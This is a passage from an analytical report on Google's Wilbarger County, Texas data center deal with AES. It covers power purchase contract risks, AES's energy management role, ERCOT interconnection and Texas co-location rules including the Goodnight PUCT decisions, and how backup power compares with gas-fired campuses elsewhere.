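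Congestion can also lead to curtailment, when ERCOT orders a plant to cut its output. In the simplest contract, AES would earn nothing for the lost output, so sellers often negotiate a payment for what the plant could have produced. A data center on the same side of the bottleneck helps here too, because it uses the power locally. Buyers, in turn, worry about negative prices. At a market price of −$10, Google would owe AES $50 for each megawatt-hour, and many buyers insist that settlement payments stop when the price falls below zero.

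If the plants are late, Google will have to buy electricity at market prices, and AES will probably owe it damages. The data center could also be late, since Four Horizons may start operating before the first two buildings are finished. Under an ordinary PPA, Google would then have to pay for the wind farm's output from the first day, even with no servers running.

A very long delay would hurt AES more. LevelTen Energy explains that plants have to be in service by the end of 2030 to receive the federal tax credits that keep PPA prices down. Developers also had to meet the first conditions by 4 July 2026. Four Horizons is scheduled to meet the 2030 deadline with more than two years left. The position of Crescent, which was still only planned, is less clear. Tariffs could also change the price before the plants are finished. S&P Global found that uncertainty about tariffs was leading buyers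 to seek rights to renegotiate.

The remaining risk is that one side defaults. AES would be most tempted to abandon the contract when market prices were far above $40, which is when Google would most want to keep it. Google would be tempted to abandon it during a long period of low prices. Sellers and buyers usually guard against default with guarantees from a parent company or a bank. Alphabet's size makes a default by Google very unlikely.

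### Why the contracts last 20 years

AES relies on contracts like these to borrow money for new plants. Lenders want a plant's income to last at least as long as the loan, so a 20-year contract lets AES spread the repayments over more years and accept a lower price for the electricity. The term isn't unusual, since most of the American plants that AES runs for Amazon and Microsoft have contracts of 15 to 20 years.

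The drawback for Google is that its commitment doesn't depend on how much computing it does, and the contracts will outlast several generations of servers. If Google no longer needed the electricity, it would still owe the contract price and would recover only the electricity's market value. At a contract price of $40/MWh and the wind prices of May 2026, it would lose about $76 million a year on the estimated output of Four Horizons. That is a lot for an electricity contract, but less than 0.05% of what Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects this year.

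Google would also tend to lose most on the PPAs when it had the least use for the power. Pexapark reported that the value of a five-year Texas solar contract fell by 5.6% on 7 April 2026, after ERCOT moved ahead with changes likely to delay many data centers. Traders were reacting to a delay in demand. If demand for computing actually fell, electricity prices would presumably fall further. If the boom continues and electricity becomes scarce, a price set in early 2026 could stay below the market price for two decades.

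### What AES does under the energy management agreement

A data center needs more than a PPA with a wind farm to keep running. In most of Texas, customers buy electricity from a retail electric provider, a company that purchases power on the wholesale market, arranges its delivery over the local utility's lines and bills the customer. The Texas Utilities Code's *Certification of Retail Electric Providers* requires a company to have a certificate from the PUCT to do this in areas open to competition. To get one, the company has to show that it has the money and technical resources to provide continuous service and that it can honor its contracts.

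Since AES is to arrange the retail supply, the data center is presumably in an area with retail competition. Neither company has said which certified provider will serve the site. It could be an AES subsidiary or an outside partner.

AES's most important task will be buying the power that the plants don't supply. In the still hour of the example, the data center is 600 MWh short. If AES bought all of it at the market price of $150 per MWh, Google's cost would be $94,000. If AES had already bought 300 MWh for every hour of the month at $50 per MWh, Google's cost would fall to $64,000. But in the windy hour AES would have to resell that hour's 300 MWh at $10 per MWh, and Google's cost would rise from $31,000 to $43,000. Advance purchases therefore work like insurance, and much of the skill lies in deciding how much to buy.

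AES could also sell the surplus in windy hours, but 100 MWh at $10 brings in only $1,000. If Google could shift 100 MWh of computing from the still hour to the windy one, it would save $14,000, because it would buy 100 MWh less at $150 and use the surplus instead of selling it. AES can forecast when shifting would save money, but only Google can decide which work can wait. It can often pause AI training for an hour, but not a search query. In a summer as calm as that of 2026, few hours would be expensive enough to justify shifting work.

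How well the arrangement works for Google will depend partly on how Google pays AES. If AES passes on the market cost of power and adds a fee, it loses nothing by overpaying. Selling the missing power at a fixed price would give AES a reason to buy well, but it would charge Google for taking the risk. A common compromise is for the two companies to share any savings against an agreed benchmark.

Because AES owns the plants, its interests can also differ from Google's when the market price falls below zero. If Google pays AES $40 for every megawatt-hour under the PPA, AES still gains by running the turbines, while Google would be better off if they stopped. Wind farms also commonly earn a tax credit for each megawatt-hour, which gives AES another reason to keep the turbines running. The agreement therefore needs a clear rule on when to shut them down.

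AES may also have electricity to sell from its other Texas plants, so as Google's energy manager it could end up buying from itself. AES already seems to have deals within its group. It lists a company called AES CE Solutions as the buyer of a West Virginia wind farm's output until 2037. Such deals are not improper, but Google would want the right to inspect the accounts and compare AES's prices with the market.

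The cheapest electricity on a still night may come from a gas plant, but Google wants carbon-free electricity at every hour. AES has no reason to pay extra for clean power unless the energy management agreement requires it. If that agreement is shorter than the 20-year purchase contracts, Google could eventually replace AES as manager and keep the plants' output at the agreed price.

### The earlier contract in Virginia

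The companies made a more demanding agreement in May 2021, when AES agreed to supply Google's Virginia data centers for ten years, backed by about 500 MW of new renewable and storage projects. AES (2021) said it would help ensure that the data centers' energy was 90% carbon-free, measured hour by hour. Bloomberg's *Google Advances Green Goal With AES Deal for Carbon-Free Power* reported that the mix included solar, wind, small hydroelectric plants and batteries, some of them owned by other developers. Energy-Storage.news' *Google gets round-the-clock renewable energy at Virginia data centres* reported that Google had been using local carbon-free electricity about 61% of the time across its data centers, with individual sites ranging from 3% to 96%.

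In Virginia, Google contracted for a result, and AES had to find a combination of plants and batteries that would match the data centers' consumption. AES therefore had to do much of the work of planning for windless nights. However, the promise to "help ensure" 90% leaves open whether AES would owe Google anything if it fell short.

The companies have announced no such percentage for Wilbarger County. The energy management agreement could include one, because AES will control the purchases needed to meet it. But Four Horizons and Crescent could not bring the full campus to 90% on their own, so AES would need batteries, more plants or carbon-free electricity from elsewhere on the Texas grid.

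## The land, the shared grid connection and the Texas rules for large customers

Electricity that Google buys from elsewhere in Texas must reach the data center through a grid connection, and connections for customers this large have become hard to get. AES had arranged one before the companies announced the deal. Sharing it with the power plants probably saved Google time. Cleanview argued that Google had skipped the queue altogether, but ERCOT's account of its rules contradicts this.

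### What AES sold with the land

A seller of powered land buys or leases a site, applies for a grid connection, pays for the studies and puts down deposits, sometimes before it has a customer. The buyer pays extra to avoid waiting for these steps. Wind and solar developers are well suited to this business because they already negotiate with rural landowners and apply for grid connections for their own plants.

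AES's annual report for 2025 describes develop-transfer agreements, in which AES develops a project and then transfers it to the customer. AES wrote that these agreements may cover data centers. In Wilbarger County, AES sold the land to a Google affiliate but is keeping the power plants. Neither company has said whether they used a develop-transfer agreement or what Google paid.

Baxtel lists the site at 808 acres, far more than the first two buildings need, since their combined floor area would cover about 45 acres on a single storey. But the site is much too small to also hold the solar plant. Solar farms usually take at least five acres per megawatt, so a 600 MW plant would need 3,000 acres or more. Google seems to have bought room for a larger campus, while the solar panels will go on other land.

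A shared connection also makes the buyer dependent on the seller. A data center with its own line to the grid can change power suppliers without changing its physical connection. If AES holds the agreements for a connection that serves both the plants and the data center, Google needs AES's cooperation for as long as it uses the site. Google would want a contractual right to keep using the connection if AES sold the plants or went bankrupt.

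### How a large customer connects to the Texas grid

ERCOT classes any site with a peak demand of 75 MW or more as a large load. ERCOT's *Questions and Answers About the Large Load Interconnection Process* (2025) sets out the steps such a customer had to follow from 15 December 2025:

1. The customer sends a request to the transmission company that owns the high-voltage lines in the area. The request includes the peak demand, the date the customer wants power and a schedule for raising its demand in stages.
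2. The transmission company and ERCOT agree on what to study, including which other proposed large customers nearby they should assume will connect.
3. The transmission company studies whether the grid could serve the new load. It looks for overloaded lines, both in normal conditions and after equipment fails, and for unstable voltages and dangerous short circuits.
4. ERCOT reviews the results and confirms how much demand the grid can reliably serve by the requested date. If the full amount requires new lines, the customer may have to start with less.
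5. The customer signs the agreements, provides financial security and tells the transmission company to start building. It has 180 days to do so, after which ERCOT can begin to treat the project as cancelled.
6. The transmission company builds whatever the studies called for.
7. ERCOT adds the customer to its computer model of the grid, checks the metering and the stability of the connection, and gives permission to switch on.

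ERCOT's reviews in step 4 are supposed to take at most 40 business days, or about eight weeks. The long delays come from other steps. New transmission lines can take years to build, and ERCOT's document gives no deadline for the transmission company's own studies. Those studies may also have to be redone, because many of the proposed data centers would use 1 GW or more, and adding or removing one can change the results for the others in the area.

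### How long the queue is

The 225 GW backlog in Cleanview's article was accurate for the end of 2025. Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year* put the total at 226 GW in November 2025, up from 63 GW at the end of 2024. The queue then nearly doubled in about six months, and RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributed much of the increase to requests submitted by Oncor, a large transmission company. Walton's *Texas, facing 438 GW queue, approves initial large-load interconnection process* (2026) reported that the queue had reached 438 GW by June, almost 90% of it data centers.

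Developers will never build most of the requested load. The total is several times the Texas grid's record demand, and Latitude Media reported that the grid had added only about 23 GW of generating capacity between 2024 and 2025. New Project Media's *ERCOT large-load requests climb to 438 GW* called the details of the underlying projects "hazy". A request costs little compared with a data center, so a developer can ask for power at several sites and build at one.

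The word "queue" is also misleading, because the projects don't wait in a single line. In November 2025, most of the requested load had no completed study for ERCOT to review, and the large loads that had ever drawn power totaled 5,302 MW, about 2% of the total. A project with finished studies and a signed agreement doesn't have to wait for 400 GW of less advanced proposals, although a new project nearby can still force it to repeat a study.

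ERCOT decided to assess projects in groups to deal with the repeated studies. The first group is called Batch Zero. *New Batch Connection Process for Large Electricity Users* (ERCOT, 2026) says that ERCOT's board adopted the new rules on 2 June 2026 and the PUCT approved them on 18 June, after more than 80 meetings with the industry. *Texas grid regulator to consider new rules for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) described the proposal as a way to streamline approvals.

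Under the new rules, a project that had already completed its studies and met certain criteria can qualify as "base load". Here the term refers to projects with a settled place in ERCOT's planning, rather than its usual meaning of steady, round-the-clock demand. Developers care a lot about this status. Arushi Sharma Frank, who writes an energy policy newsletter, reported that the only member of the public to speak on the item at the PUCT's meeting was a developer's lawyer. He wanted the commission to make ERCOT settle his client's eligibility before 10 July.

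The Wilbarger data center probably qualifies. AES had secured "interconnection agreements" by February 2026, and a large load normally signs its agreement only after ERCOT has approved its studies. The main doubt is whether those agreements cover the data center or only the power plants.

### The governor's audit

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center in the queue. Projects that fail to disclose their ownership, finances, water use and effects on the community could be refused access to the grid (Patel, 2026, *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue*). ERCOT postponed the next phase of Batch Zero, which had been due to begin on 7 August. It then planned to survey more than 400 data centers (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*) and aimed to complete the audit by December (Walton, 2026, *ERCOT aims to complete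 Texas governor's data center audit by December*).

Patel and Walton both described the order as a pause on new data center connections, but the law firm White & Case wrote in *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* that the governor's letter changed no policy and only collected information. Both accounts can be right, since approvals stopped while the rules for approving a project stayed the same.

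The audit is more likely to mean paperwork than delay for the Wilbarger County data center. The project probably has to respond, and the state would then learn who controls the shell company named in the building registrations. The first buildings aren't due for completion until March 2028, so a pause of a few months in 2026 should do little harm if the site's studies are complete. If they aren't, the site would depend on Batch Zero, like other projects.

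The cost of delays from the audit also gives a rough idea of the value of powered land. Patel's second article, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load* (2026), reports an estimate by the research firm BloombergNEF that the delays could cost projects up to $15 billion. That is about $300 million per gigawatt, or $256 million for an 850 MW campus. Even if the true cost is a fraction of that, a buyer could reasonably pay far more for land with a secure connection than for the same land without one.

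### Cleanview's 18-month argument

Cleanview argued that the deal "enables Google to skip Texas' large load queue" and get power in 18 months instead of more than five years. It said that the backlog forces new data centers to wait for years, but that AES had already spent years securing a connection for its wind and solar project, and that "a recent rule change" lets a co-located data center "piggyback" on a power plant's interconnection agreement. The wind farm is due to start up in August 2027, 18 months after the announcement. Cleanview concluded that renewable plants beside a data center can provide power as quickly as the gas plants that Amazon and Meta are building.

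The piggybacking claim is the weakest part because ERCOT says a new large load that shares a connection with a new power plant "must be evaluated through the Large Load Interconnection Process", while the plant goes through a separate process for generators. The plant's owner also has to sign a new or amended interconnection agreement that includes the data center. A generator's agreement therefore doesn't entitle a customer to draw power. An approved study doesn't guarantee permission to switch on either.

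Cleanview didn't name the rule change. It may have meant ERCOT's new procedures, which took effect in December 2025, the same month AES filed its document. Those procedures relaxed one requirement by raising the threshold for co-located customers from 20 MW to the 75 MW that already applied to other customers. The Wilbarger data center, at 850 MW, is far above both thresholds.

A more modest version of the claim could be true. Under the interim rules that applied until December 2025, a proposed data center became a "must-study" load once ERCOT had approved its basic study and it had a suitable agreement. Studies of its neighbors then had to take it into account. A data center beside a power plant could meet the agreement requirement through an amendment to the plant's agreement. AES's December filing may have been such an amendment, since it described an 850 MW data center joining an existing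 wind and solar project. If so, Google would have used AES's paperwork to secure its position early, ahead of much of the later surge in requests, but the data center would still have gone through the studies.

The figure of more than five years is hard to check because Cleanview inferred it from the size of the backlog, which is weak evidence of how long a well-prepared project takes. Five years may well be right for a site that needs a long new transmission line, and too high for one beside a strong part of the grid. Cleanview also made a comparison with Virginia, where it estimated a wait until the early 2030s, but Virginia has a different grid with its own shortages.

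The 18 months run from the press release to the start of the wind farm, not the data center. The schedule on Zabalist has the first building finished on 31 March 2028, 25 months after the announcement. Google could switch on some equipment before then, but neither company has said Google will do so. The county had already spent about two years working with both companies before the announcement, so the whole project will have taken around four years by March 2028. Google may have waited much less than that if AES did the early work before Google committed to the site.

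### What a shared connection can save

A shared connection has practical advantages even if it doesn't avoid the studies. The same substation and line can carry electricity in both directions, so equipment built to export most of the output of 1,545 MW of wind and solar plants could also bring in 850 MW for a data center. The transmission company may therefore have less to build. Substations and large transformers can take years to order and install, and AES would have needed them for its plants anyway.

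The data center also makes exporting power easier. On the windy spring afternoon described earlier, the public lines would have to carry only the 227 MW surplus instead of the plants' whole output.

Even if the grid can take the plants' output, it may not be able to supply the site whenever they stop. Studies for a wind farm test whether the grid can carry its output away on a windy day, while studies for a data center test whether enough electricity can reach it on a still evening, possibly from hundreds of miles away, with the voltage staying stable. The lines near the site might be adequate for exports but too weak for imports, so ERCOT has a good physical reason to require both sets of studies.

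A site can reduce the need for new lines by agreeing to a firm cap on its net use of the grid. White & Case describes such an option under Batch Zero, the "Withdrawal-Limited Private Use Network". If the cap at Wilbarger were 400 MW, for example, and the plants were producing 47 MW on a still winter evening, the data center could use only 447 MW, about half its full load. It would have to shut down the rest or run it on batteries or generators. No public document shows that AES or Google has chosen this option.

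### Senate Bill 6 and rule 25.205

In 2025 the Texas legislature passed Senate Bill 6, which set new rules for large electricity customers. One part addresses the concern that a data center built beside an existing power plant could take electricity the plant used to supply to the grid, leaving less for other customers.

Counsel Stack's *CO-LOCATION OF LARGE LOAD CUSTOMER WITH EXISTING GENERATION RESOURCE* reproduces section 39.169 of the Texas Utilities Code. The section applies to a net metering arrangement between a new large load and an operating plant that had registered with ERCOT as a stand-alone generator by 1 September 2025. The plant's owner must notify ERCOT before the arrangement begins. Once ERCOT has all the information it needs, it has 120 days to study the effects and make a recommendation. The PUCT then has 60 days to approve the arrangement, reject it or attach conditions.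 If the PUCT misses that deadline, the arrangement counts as approved.

The one condition the law requires is that, when ERCOT expects an emergency, a plant must make at least as much dispatchable capacity (capacity ERCOT can call on when needed) available to the grid as it did before the arrangement. The PUCT may also set conditions that require the customer to reduce its use at certain times, or that protect other customers from the cost of transmission lines the arrangement leaves underused. The PUCT must review any condition without an end date at least every five years.

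A plant is exempt if its registration already included a co-located large load when the plant first started up, even if the load itself came later. The only other exemption is for plants in which the customer's parent company already held a majority interest on 1 January 2025. Google could not use this ownership exemption for plants it acquired with Intersect, because it completed that purchase in March 2026.

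The PUCT adopted rule 25.205 to turn the law into detailed requirements (Texas Secretary of State, 2026). According to White & Case, a co-located customer must be able to cut its entire consumption within 30 minutes of an emergency instruction, without payment. It can't meet that duty by arranging capacity elsewhere, and it can't take part in demand response programs, which pay customers to use less electricity when the grid is under stress. If the arrangement causes a shared transmission asset to carry at least 25% less power than expected, the companies can be liable for the cost.

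### Whether the rule covers AES's new plants

Four Horizons was still under construction at the end of 2025, and Crescent was still planned. Neither was an "operating facility" on 1 September 2025, so the law's plain wording allows the data center to share a connection with them without the PUCT's approval. The title of rule 25.205 also refers to "an Existing Generation Resource".

ERCOT words the test slightly differently, asking whether a stand-alone plant was "modeled in ERCOT's systems" by that date, which could conceivably include a plant that had not yet started operating. Four Horizons was about two years from its planned start, so it is unlikely to have been in the model that early. If it was, AES would have a strong argument because the law itself refers to operating facilities.

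| Arrangement | Large-load studies | PUCT approval under section 39.169 |
|---|---|---|
| Data center shares a connection with new plants | Yes | No |
| Data center has its own connection | Yes | No |
| Data center shares a connection with a stand-alone plant operating by September 2025 | Yes | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

The Wilbarger project falls in the first row if AES builds a shared connection for the plants, and in the second if it doesn't. Either way, it needs the studies but not the approval. Neither White & Case's review of the first net metering cases nor Utility Dive's report on them mentions Wilbarger County, which is consistent with the project not needing approval. The law requires the PUCT to post its decision on every notice it considers, so a decision on the site would be public.

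The start-up exemption gives AES a second defense. The wind farm may begin operating months before the data center and look like an ordinary stand-alone plant for a while, but this doesn't matter if AES includes the data center in the plant's registration from the start. Later expansion should also be safe because the cut-off date is fixed. Unless the legislature changes the law, plants that start up in 2027 will still not count as "existing" under this section when Google adds buildings in the 2030s. But if AES added an older Texas wind farm to the shared connection to help fill gaps in supply, it would probably need the PUCT's approval for that addition.

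### Rules that apply without an existing plant

Other parts of Senate Bill 6 cover large customers in general. The law lets ERCOT disconnect data centers during grid emergencies, Utility Dive reported. Large customers must also disclose on-site backup generation that can serve at least half of their demand, according to October slides from the Public Utility Commission of Texas (2025). In or shortly before an energy emergency, ERCOT may tell those customers to run their backup or cut their use, but only after it has called on nearly all the resources available through the market.

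The slides list the disclosure requirement under Project 58481, the PUCT's separate rule on connecting large loads. The commission had not finished that rule in December 2025, when ERCOT warned that the rule could change the connection process and delay some projects. The batch process approved in June 2026 changes ERCOT's planning rules but does not complete Project 58481. The Project 58481 rule matters more to the Wilbarger County data center than rule 25.205 does, because it covers customers beside new power plants as well as old ones.

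Data centers could face further limits because they tend to disconnect when the voltage dips briefly, as it can after a lightning strike. If several large ones do so at once, the sudden drop in demand can destabilize the grid. ERCOT has therefore proposed a standard that would require them to stay connected through such dips. A site that had met certain development milestones by 14 November 2025 could receive a limited exemption. AES filed its document about the Wilbarger data center in December, so the site may have missed that date. In the meantime, ERCOT can let a data center that fails its tests switch on, on the condition that its power use can be curtailed.

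### The Goodnight decisions

The first arrangements to go through the new approval process were at Goodnight, Google's campus in Armstrong County. Crusoe, a data center developer, planned to put two loads totaling 525 MW (265 MW and 260 MW) behind the grid connection of the existing 265.5 MW Goodnight wind farm.

The PUCT approved the 265 MW load on 23 April 2026, in Docket 58881. Webb (2026), in *Texas regulators let data center tap existing wind farm*, reported a 5–0 vote and quoted a regulator who called the arrangement the "first of its kind" for the state's main grid. Docket 59220 covered the 260 MW load. White & Case describes it as the first test of the law, although the firm's footnotes cite the April order. Docket 59220 was the second approval but the first to decide what happens when the load is much larger than the power plant.

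Crusoe and the wind farm's owner applied on 9 January 2026. In March, Crusoe transferred the data center assets to Ensign Infrastructure, which replaced it as the customer. ERCOT recommended approval on the condition that the new load could shut down completely within 30 minutes. The April order already required the same of the neighboring load, so all 525 MW would have to be able to go offline.

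The companies called this double-counting. They argued that the law was meant to make up for the generation that an arrangement takes away from the grid. The wind farm could never produce more than 265.5 MW, and the first data center already had to give up about that much. ERCOT replied that developers could otherwise pair a very large data center with a small power plant and leave most of the load beyond ERCOT's control.

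The commission sided with ERCOT. If only one data center shut down, it reasoned, the other would absorb the wind farm's output before any of it reached the grid. Suppose an emergency occurs when the wind farm is producing 100 MW:

| Data centers running | Wind power reaching the grid | Power drawn from the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0 | 425 MW |
| Only the 260 MW load | 0 | 160 MW |
| Neither | 100 MW | 0 |

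The commission was right that no wind power reaches the grid until both data centers have shut down. But the companies also had a point, because shutting down the second data center improves the grid's balance by 260 MW, as much as shutting down any other customer of that size. An identical data center across the road, with its own connection, would not have had to accept the 30-minute condition under this section of the law. The best justification for treating the two cases differently is the commission's other argument, that the companies had accepted the risk of shutdowns in exchange for a faster connection.

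Crusoe also warned that sudden shutdowns could damage servers and lose data. The commission treated this as a commercial risk for the companies to manage, but made a small concession by asking ERCOT to give at least 60 minutes' notice "when practicable". The operator can volunteer to respond within ten minutes, but it can't earn money from demand response. Ensign objected that this ban would deprive ERCOT of flexible customers when the grid was under strain, but the commission rejected that argument too.

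The conditions also bind any future owner of the wind farm or the data center. Between three and five years after the order, the companies must ask the PUCT whether to keep, change or end the conditions. ERCOT found no transmission lines that the arrangement would leave stranded or underused, so no proceeding was needed to protect other customers from the costs of such lines. The gas producer BKV and an association of power companies argued that the conditions would discourage similar projects, but the final order didn't address their objection. PUCT staff had said the two had no standing, and the law limits participation in such cases to the commission, ERCOT, the local utility and the companies in the arrangement.

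Utility Dive dates the order 23 July 2026, and White & Case dates it 24 July. The PUCT's votes in April and June were both on Thursdays, and 23 July was a Thursday, so the commissioners probably voted that day and issued the written order the next day. The order came about six and a half months after the application.

### What Goodnight means for Wilbarger County

If the PUCT applied the same reasoning to the Wilbarger campus, Google would have to be able to shut down all 850 MW of load within 30 minutes, regardless of how much the plants were producing. On the still winter evening, that would return only 47 MW of wind power to the grid and reduce the data center's draw from the grid by 803 MW.

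Those conditions appear to have no legal basis here because the plants are new. ERCOT's objection to small plants beside very large loads would also be weaker, since the plants are much larger relative to the data center than at Goodnight. Yet on a windless night both sites would burden the grid in much the same way, so a regulator concerned about emergencies might give little weight to the difference in turbines.

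Avoiding the Goodnight conditions could earn Google money as well as reduce downtime. If the Wilbarger data center is outside rule 25.205, the rule's ban on paid demand response doesn't apply to it. Google could then be paid to pause some AI training when electricity is scarce, and AES could arrange the payments as part of the energy management agreement. The Goodnight order requires Google's other campus to make a larger and less predictable cut in its electricity use without payment.

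The law gives developers a reason to build new plants instead of attaching data centers to old ones, and building new plants is broadly what Google and AES are doing. The PUCT's separate rule for large loads could weaken that incentive by imposing similar duties on every new data center. How the commission will treat plants that can run on demand is also unclear. Utility Dive pointed to a pending application from Amazon and the power company Vistra for a campus beside the Comanche Peak nuclear plant. That decision will show whether a data center with a steadier source of power gets less strict terms, but it won't settle what ERCOT can require of a data center built with new power plants.

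## Grid backup compared with on-site gas and other supplies

Wind and solar plants can't by themselves provide firm power, which is electricity available at any hour in any weather. If AES's plants for Google are Four Horizons and Crescent, the full Wilbarger campus would be about 803 MW short on a still winter evening. The grid will probably cover that shortfall. At other sites, Google and its competitors are building gas engines, turbines and fuel cells for the same purpose.

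### What can replace wind and solar

A grid connection lets a data center draw on hundreds of power plants. The owner doesn't have to build a backup plant that would sit idle on windy days, because the grid's plants can serve other customers then. But the grid may be short of power on the same still evenings when the data center needs backup, and ERCOT can order large customers to cut their use in an emergency.

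Batteries only store electricity, and most grid batteries run down within a few hours, though longer-lasting ones are starting to appear. According to POWER Magazine's *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex*, Google is supporting an iron-air battery in Minnesota that can deliver 300 MW and hold 30,000 MWh, enough for 100 hours at full output. That is nearly three times the energy Wilbarger would need for a 14-hour winter night. But because the battery can deliver only 300 MW, Wilbarger would need three of them to supply enough power.

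On-site gas engines and turbines can run as long as the pipeline delivers fuel. Fuel cells can run on the same gas, but they turn it into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. All three emit carbon dioxide.

Google can also reduce its computing. POWER Magazine reported that it has contracts with five utilities to cut or shift up to 1 GW of demand when their grids are under stress, though none of the five serves Texas. Cutting demand works well for a few hours on a hot afternoon, but over a windless week it would mean leaving expensive servers switched off.

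Most data centers also have diesel generators for power failures. Air permits usually limit how many hours a year these can run, so they couldn't cover the 3,200 hours or more when the full campus would need another supply.

### What is known about backup at Wilbarger

The February announcement does not describe any backup power. AES's agreement to arrange retail supply is the best official evidence that the data center will use the grid, since a site that produced all its own power would not need a retail supplier. Cleanview also expected Google to rely on the grid, but neither AES nor Google has said so.

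The building registrations mention electrical yards, which often hold emergency generators, but give no details. Google could add batteries or gas power later. A gas plant would need a state air permit, so the public would probably learn of it before it started running.

### How other deals handle the same problem

The table compares Wilbarger with six other arrangements. Five supply Google, and Chevron's supplies Microsoft.

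| Site or deal | Main supply | Connection | Supply when wind and sun fail | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilbarger County, Texas | Probably 945 MW of wind and 545–600 MW of solar | Grid, probably through equipment shared with the plants | Not announced, probably the grid | Wind farm due between late 2027 and mid-2028 |
| Haskell County, Texas | 640 MW of solar | Plant beside the data center | 1,300 MWh of batteries, then presumably the grid | Plant due to start in June 2026, data center under construction |
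| Meitner, Gray and Roberts Counties, Texas | More than 1 GW of wind, solar and batteries | Plants beside the data center | Batteries and 278 MW of gas engines | Gas engines planned for 2028 |
| TotalEnergies solar, Texas | 1 GW of solar | Grid, with an option to put a data center beside the plant | The grid, with batteries optional | Construction due to start in spring 2026 |
| Cheyenne, Wyoming | 702 MW of fuel cells and other gas-fired generation | Private network with up to 590 MW from the grid | The same gas-fired supply | Fuel cells in full service by December 2028 |
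| Project Kilby, West Texas | 2.67 GW of gas | Plant beside the data center, with no grid connection at first | The same gas-fired supply | First power in 2028 |
| Steel River, Arkansas | 1.6 GW of solar | The local utility's grid | 1,900 MWh of batteries and the grid | 2029 |

Haskell has the most storage of Google's Texas sites with published figures, but its batteries could power only a small data center through the night. Their 1,300 MWh would supply an average of 93 MW over a 14-hour winter night. Google hasn't said how much power the data center will use, but a large campus would need several times that. When Google announced the site in November 2025, it argued that co-location would reduce the need for new infrastructure and make better use of the existing grid, but it did not claim that the site could run without the grid.

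The solar deal with TotalEnergies, a French energy company, would cover even less of a data center's needs. TotalEnergies (2026) said its two contracts would supply 28 million MWh over 15 years, an average of 213 MW, from the 805 MW Wichita and 195 MW Mustang Creek plants. The deal includes an option to place a 1.5 GW data center beside the panels, according to S&P Global's *TotalEnergies targets AI-driven growth with premium power deals for data centers* (2026). At full load, such a data center would get 14% of its annual electricity from the two plants. The option is valuable because TotalEnergies would also supply land and a grid connection. An executive said such packages earn the company about 10% more than selling the same power to other types of customer, which gives a rough idea of what AES might charge for similar services.

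Google will buy the output of the first two phases of the Steel River project, which will feed the Entergy Arkansas grid rather than sit beside a data center. Entergy Arkansas supplies one Google data center and will supply another planned for West Memphis (Spector, *Google buys power from record-busting solar-battery site in Arkansas*). Google is also investing in the project (Conkling and Scott, 2026, *Our largest solar and battery storage project ever*). The project's full 2,900 MWh of storage includes a third phase that Google hasn't contracted to buy. Google's share of the storage would fill Wilbarger's 803 MW gap for less than two and a half hours. In Arkansas, the utility has to supply the power that the project doesn't, and Entergy Arkansas is one of the five utilities that can ask Google to reduce its computing.

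### The sites that use gas

Meitner is the closest comparison with Wilbarger because it also combines wind and solar beside a Google data center in rural Texas. Intersect said most of the site's power would be clean from the first day, with gas supplying an unspecified minority share. Global Energy Monitor's *Meitner Energy Center*, which draws on permit files, lists 278.2 MW of Caterpillar gas engines and another 49.4 MW of backup units, all owned by an Alphabet subsidiary.

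POWER Magazine noted that Google hadn't disclosed the data center's peak demand. If the engines have to power the whole data center through a still night, its load can't be much above 278 MW. A larger data center would also need the grid or a lot of storage. AES would need nearly three times as many engines to do the same job at Wilbarger.

The Wyoming site uses far more gas. Google announced it in November 2026 (Walter, 2026, in *Investing in Wyoming's infrastructure, energy and workforce*). American Electric Power (AEP), a utility unrelated to AES, is developing the fuel cell plant and will sell its output to Google for 20 years. The contract is take-or-pay, so Google pays whether or not it uses the power (Ehsan, 2026, in *Google Is Spending $17 Billion on a Wyoming Data Center*). Tallgrass and Black Hills will supply more gas-fired power.

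*AEP to Invest $4B in 702 MW Bloom Energy Fuel Cell Plant* (Williams, 2026) reported that the Wyoming data center will also have up to 590 MW of grid service from Black Hills, which will manage about 2.1 GW of other resources on a private network. The total of about 2.7 GW matches the campus size that Ehsan gives from earlier site plans. On those figures, the grid could supply at most 22% of the Wyoming campus's full load. The full Wilbarger campus would rely on the grid for 94% of its load on the still winter evening.

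Microsoft's site in West Texas is the most independent of the grid. Chevron has agreed to supply it with power for 20 years from a plant called Project Kilby, which will mostly use large GE Vernova turbines (tEDmag's *Chevron and Microsoft Sign 20-Year Texas Power Deal*). Lee (2026) reported in *Chevron inks deal to power Microsoft data center in Texas* that the plant won't have a grid connection at first. When Chevron signed the deal in June 2026, it hadn't started construction and didn't expect to make its final investment decision until the end of the year.

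### The argument that Wilbarger makes on-site gas unnecessary

According to Cleanview's headline, Google is "proving" that developers can build large data centers quickly without "on-site gas". The article was a reply to Amazon and Meta, which had said they needed gas plants because renewable power from the grid would take too long.

The Wilbarger data center can serve as a model for other projects only if it runs without its own gas plant, the grid supplies power when the wind isn't blowing, and other developers can do the same.

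The Wilbarger data center can probably run without its own gas plant. Data centers have relied on the grid for decades, and nothing about this site suggests that it can't. But "proving" was too strong a word in February 2026, when neither the wind farm nor the data center was running, and it still is, since the first buildings aren't due until March 2028.

The site will also use gas indirectly. On a windless winter evening, much of the extra electricity on the Texas grid comes from gas plants, so much of the 803 MW would come from burning gas elsewhere. The headline's wording, "on-site gas", is accurate, but it does not mean that large data centers can do without gas.

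The grid can cover one campus's shortfall when there is little wind. A gap of 803 MW is less than 1% of record demand in Texas, and prices in the summer of 2026 showed that solar plants and batteries had made shortages less common. But in a severe shortage, ERCOT could order the campus to cut its power use. Without firm power of its own, Google would then have to shut down most of its servers or run whatever emergency generators it has.

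The argument for grid backup is most likely to fail if other developers copy the site. Ten campuses like Wilbarger would draw about 8 GW from the grid on the same windless evening. Someone would have to build gas plants or long-duration batteries to supply that power, and they might stand idle for much of the year. Each developer could accurately say it had built no on-site gas, even if new gas plants elsewhere were backing up its campus.

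Developers would also need a place with good wind, good sun, spare land and a well-advanced grid connection. AES had all of these at Wilbarger, but few sellers could offer the same today because permitted wind projects are scarce. At least one other company, TotalEnergies, is selling a similar package, though with solar alone. Politics may also matter. Ehsan reported that Gina Hinojosa won the November 2026 election for governor of Texas after campaigning on a statewide moratorium on new data centers.

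### The case for gas

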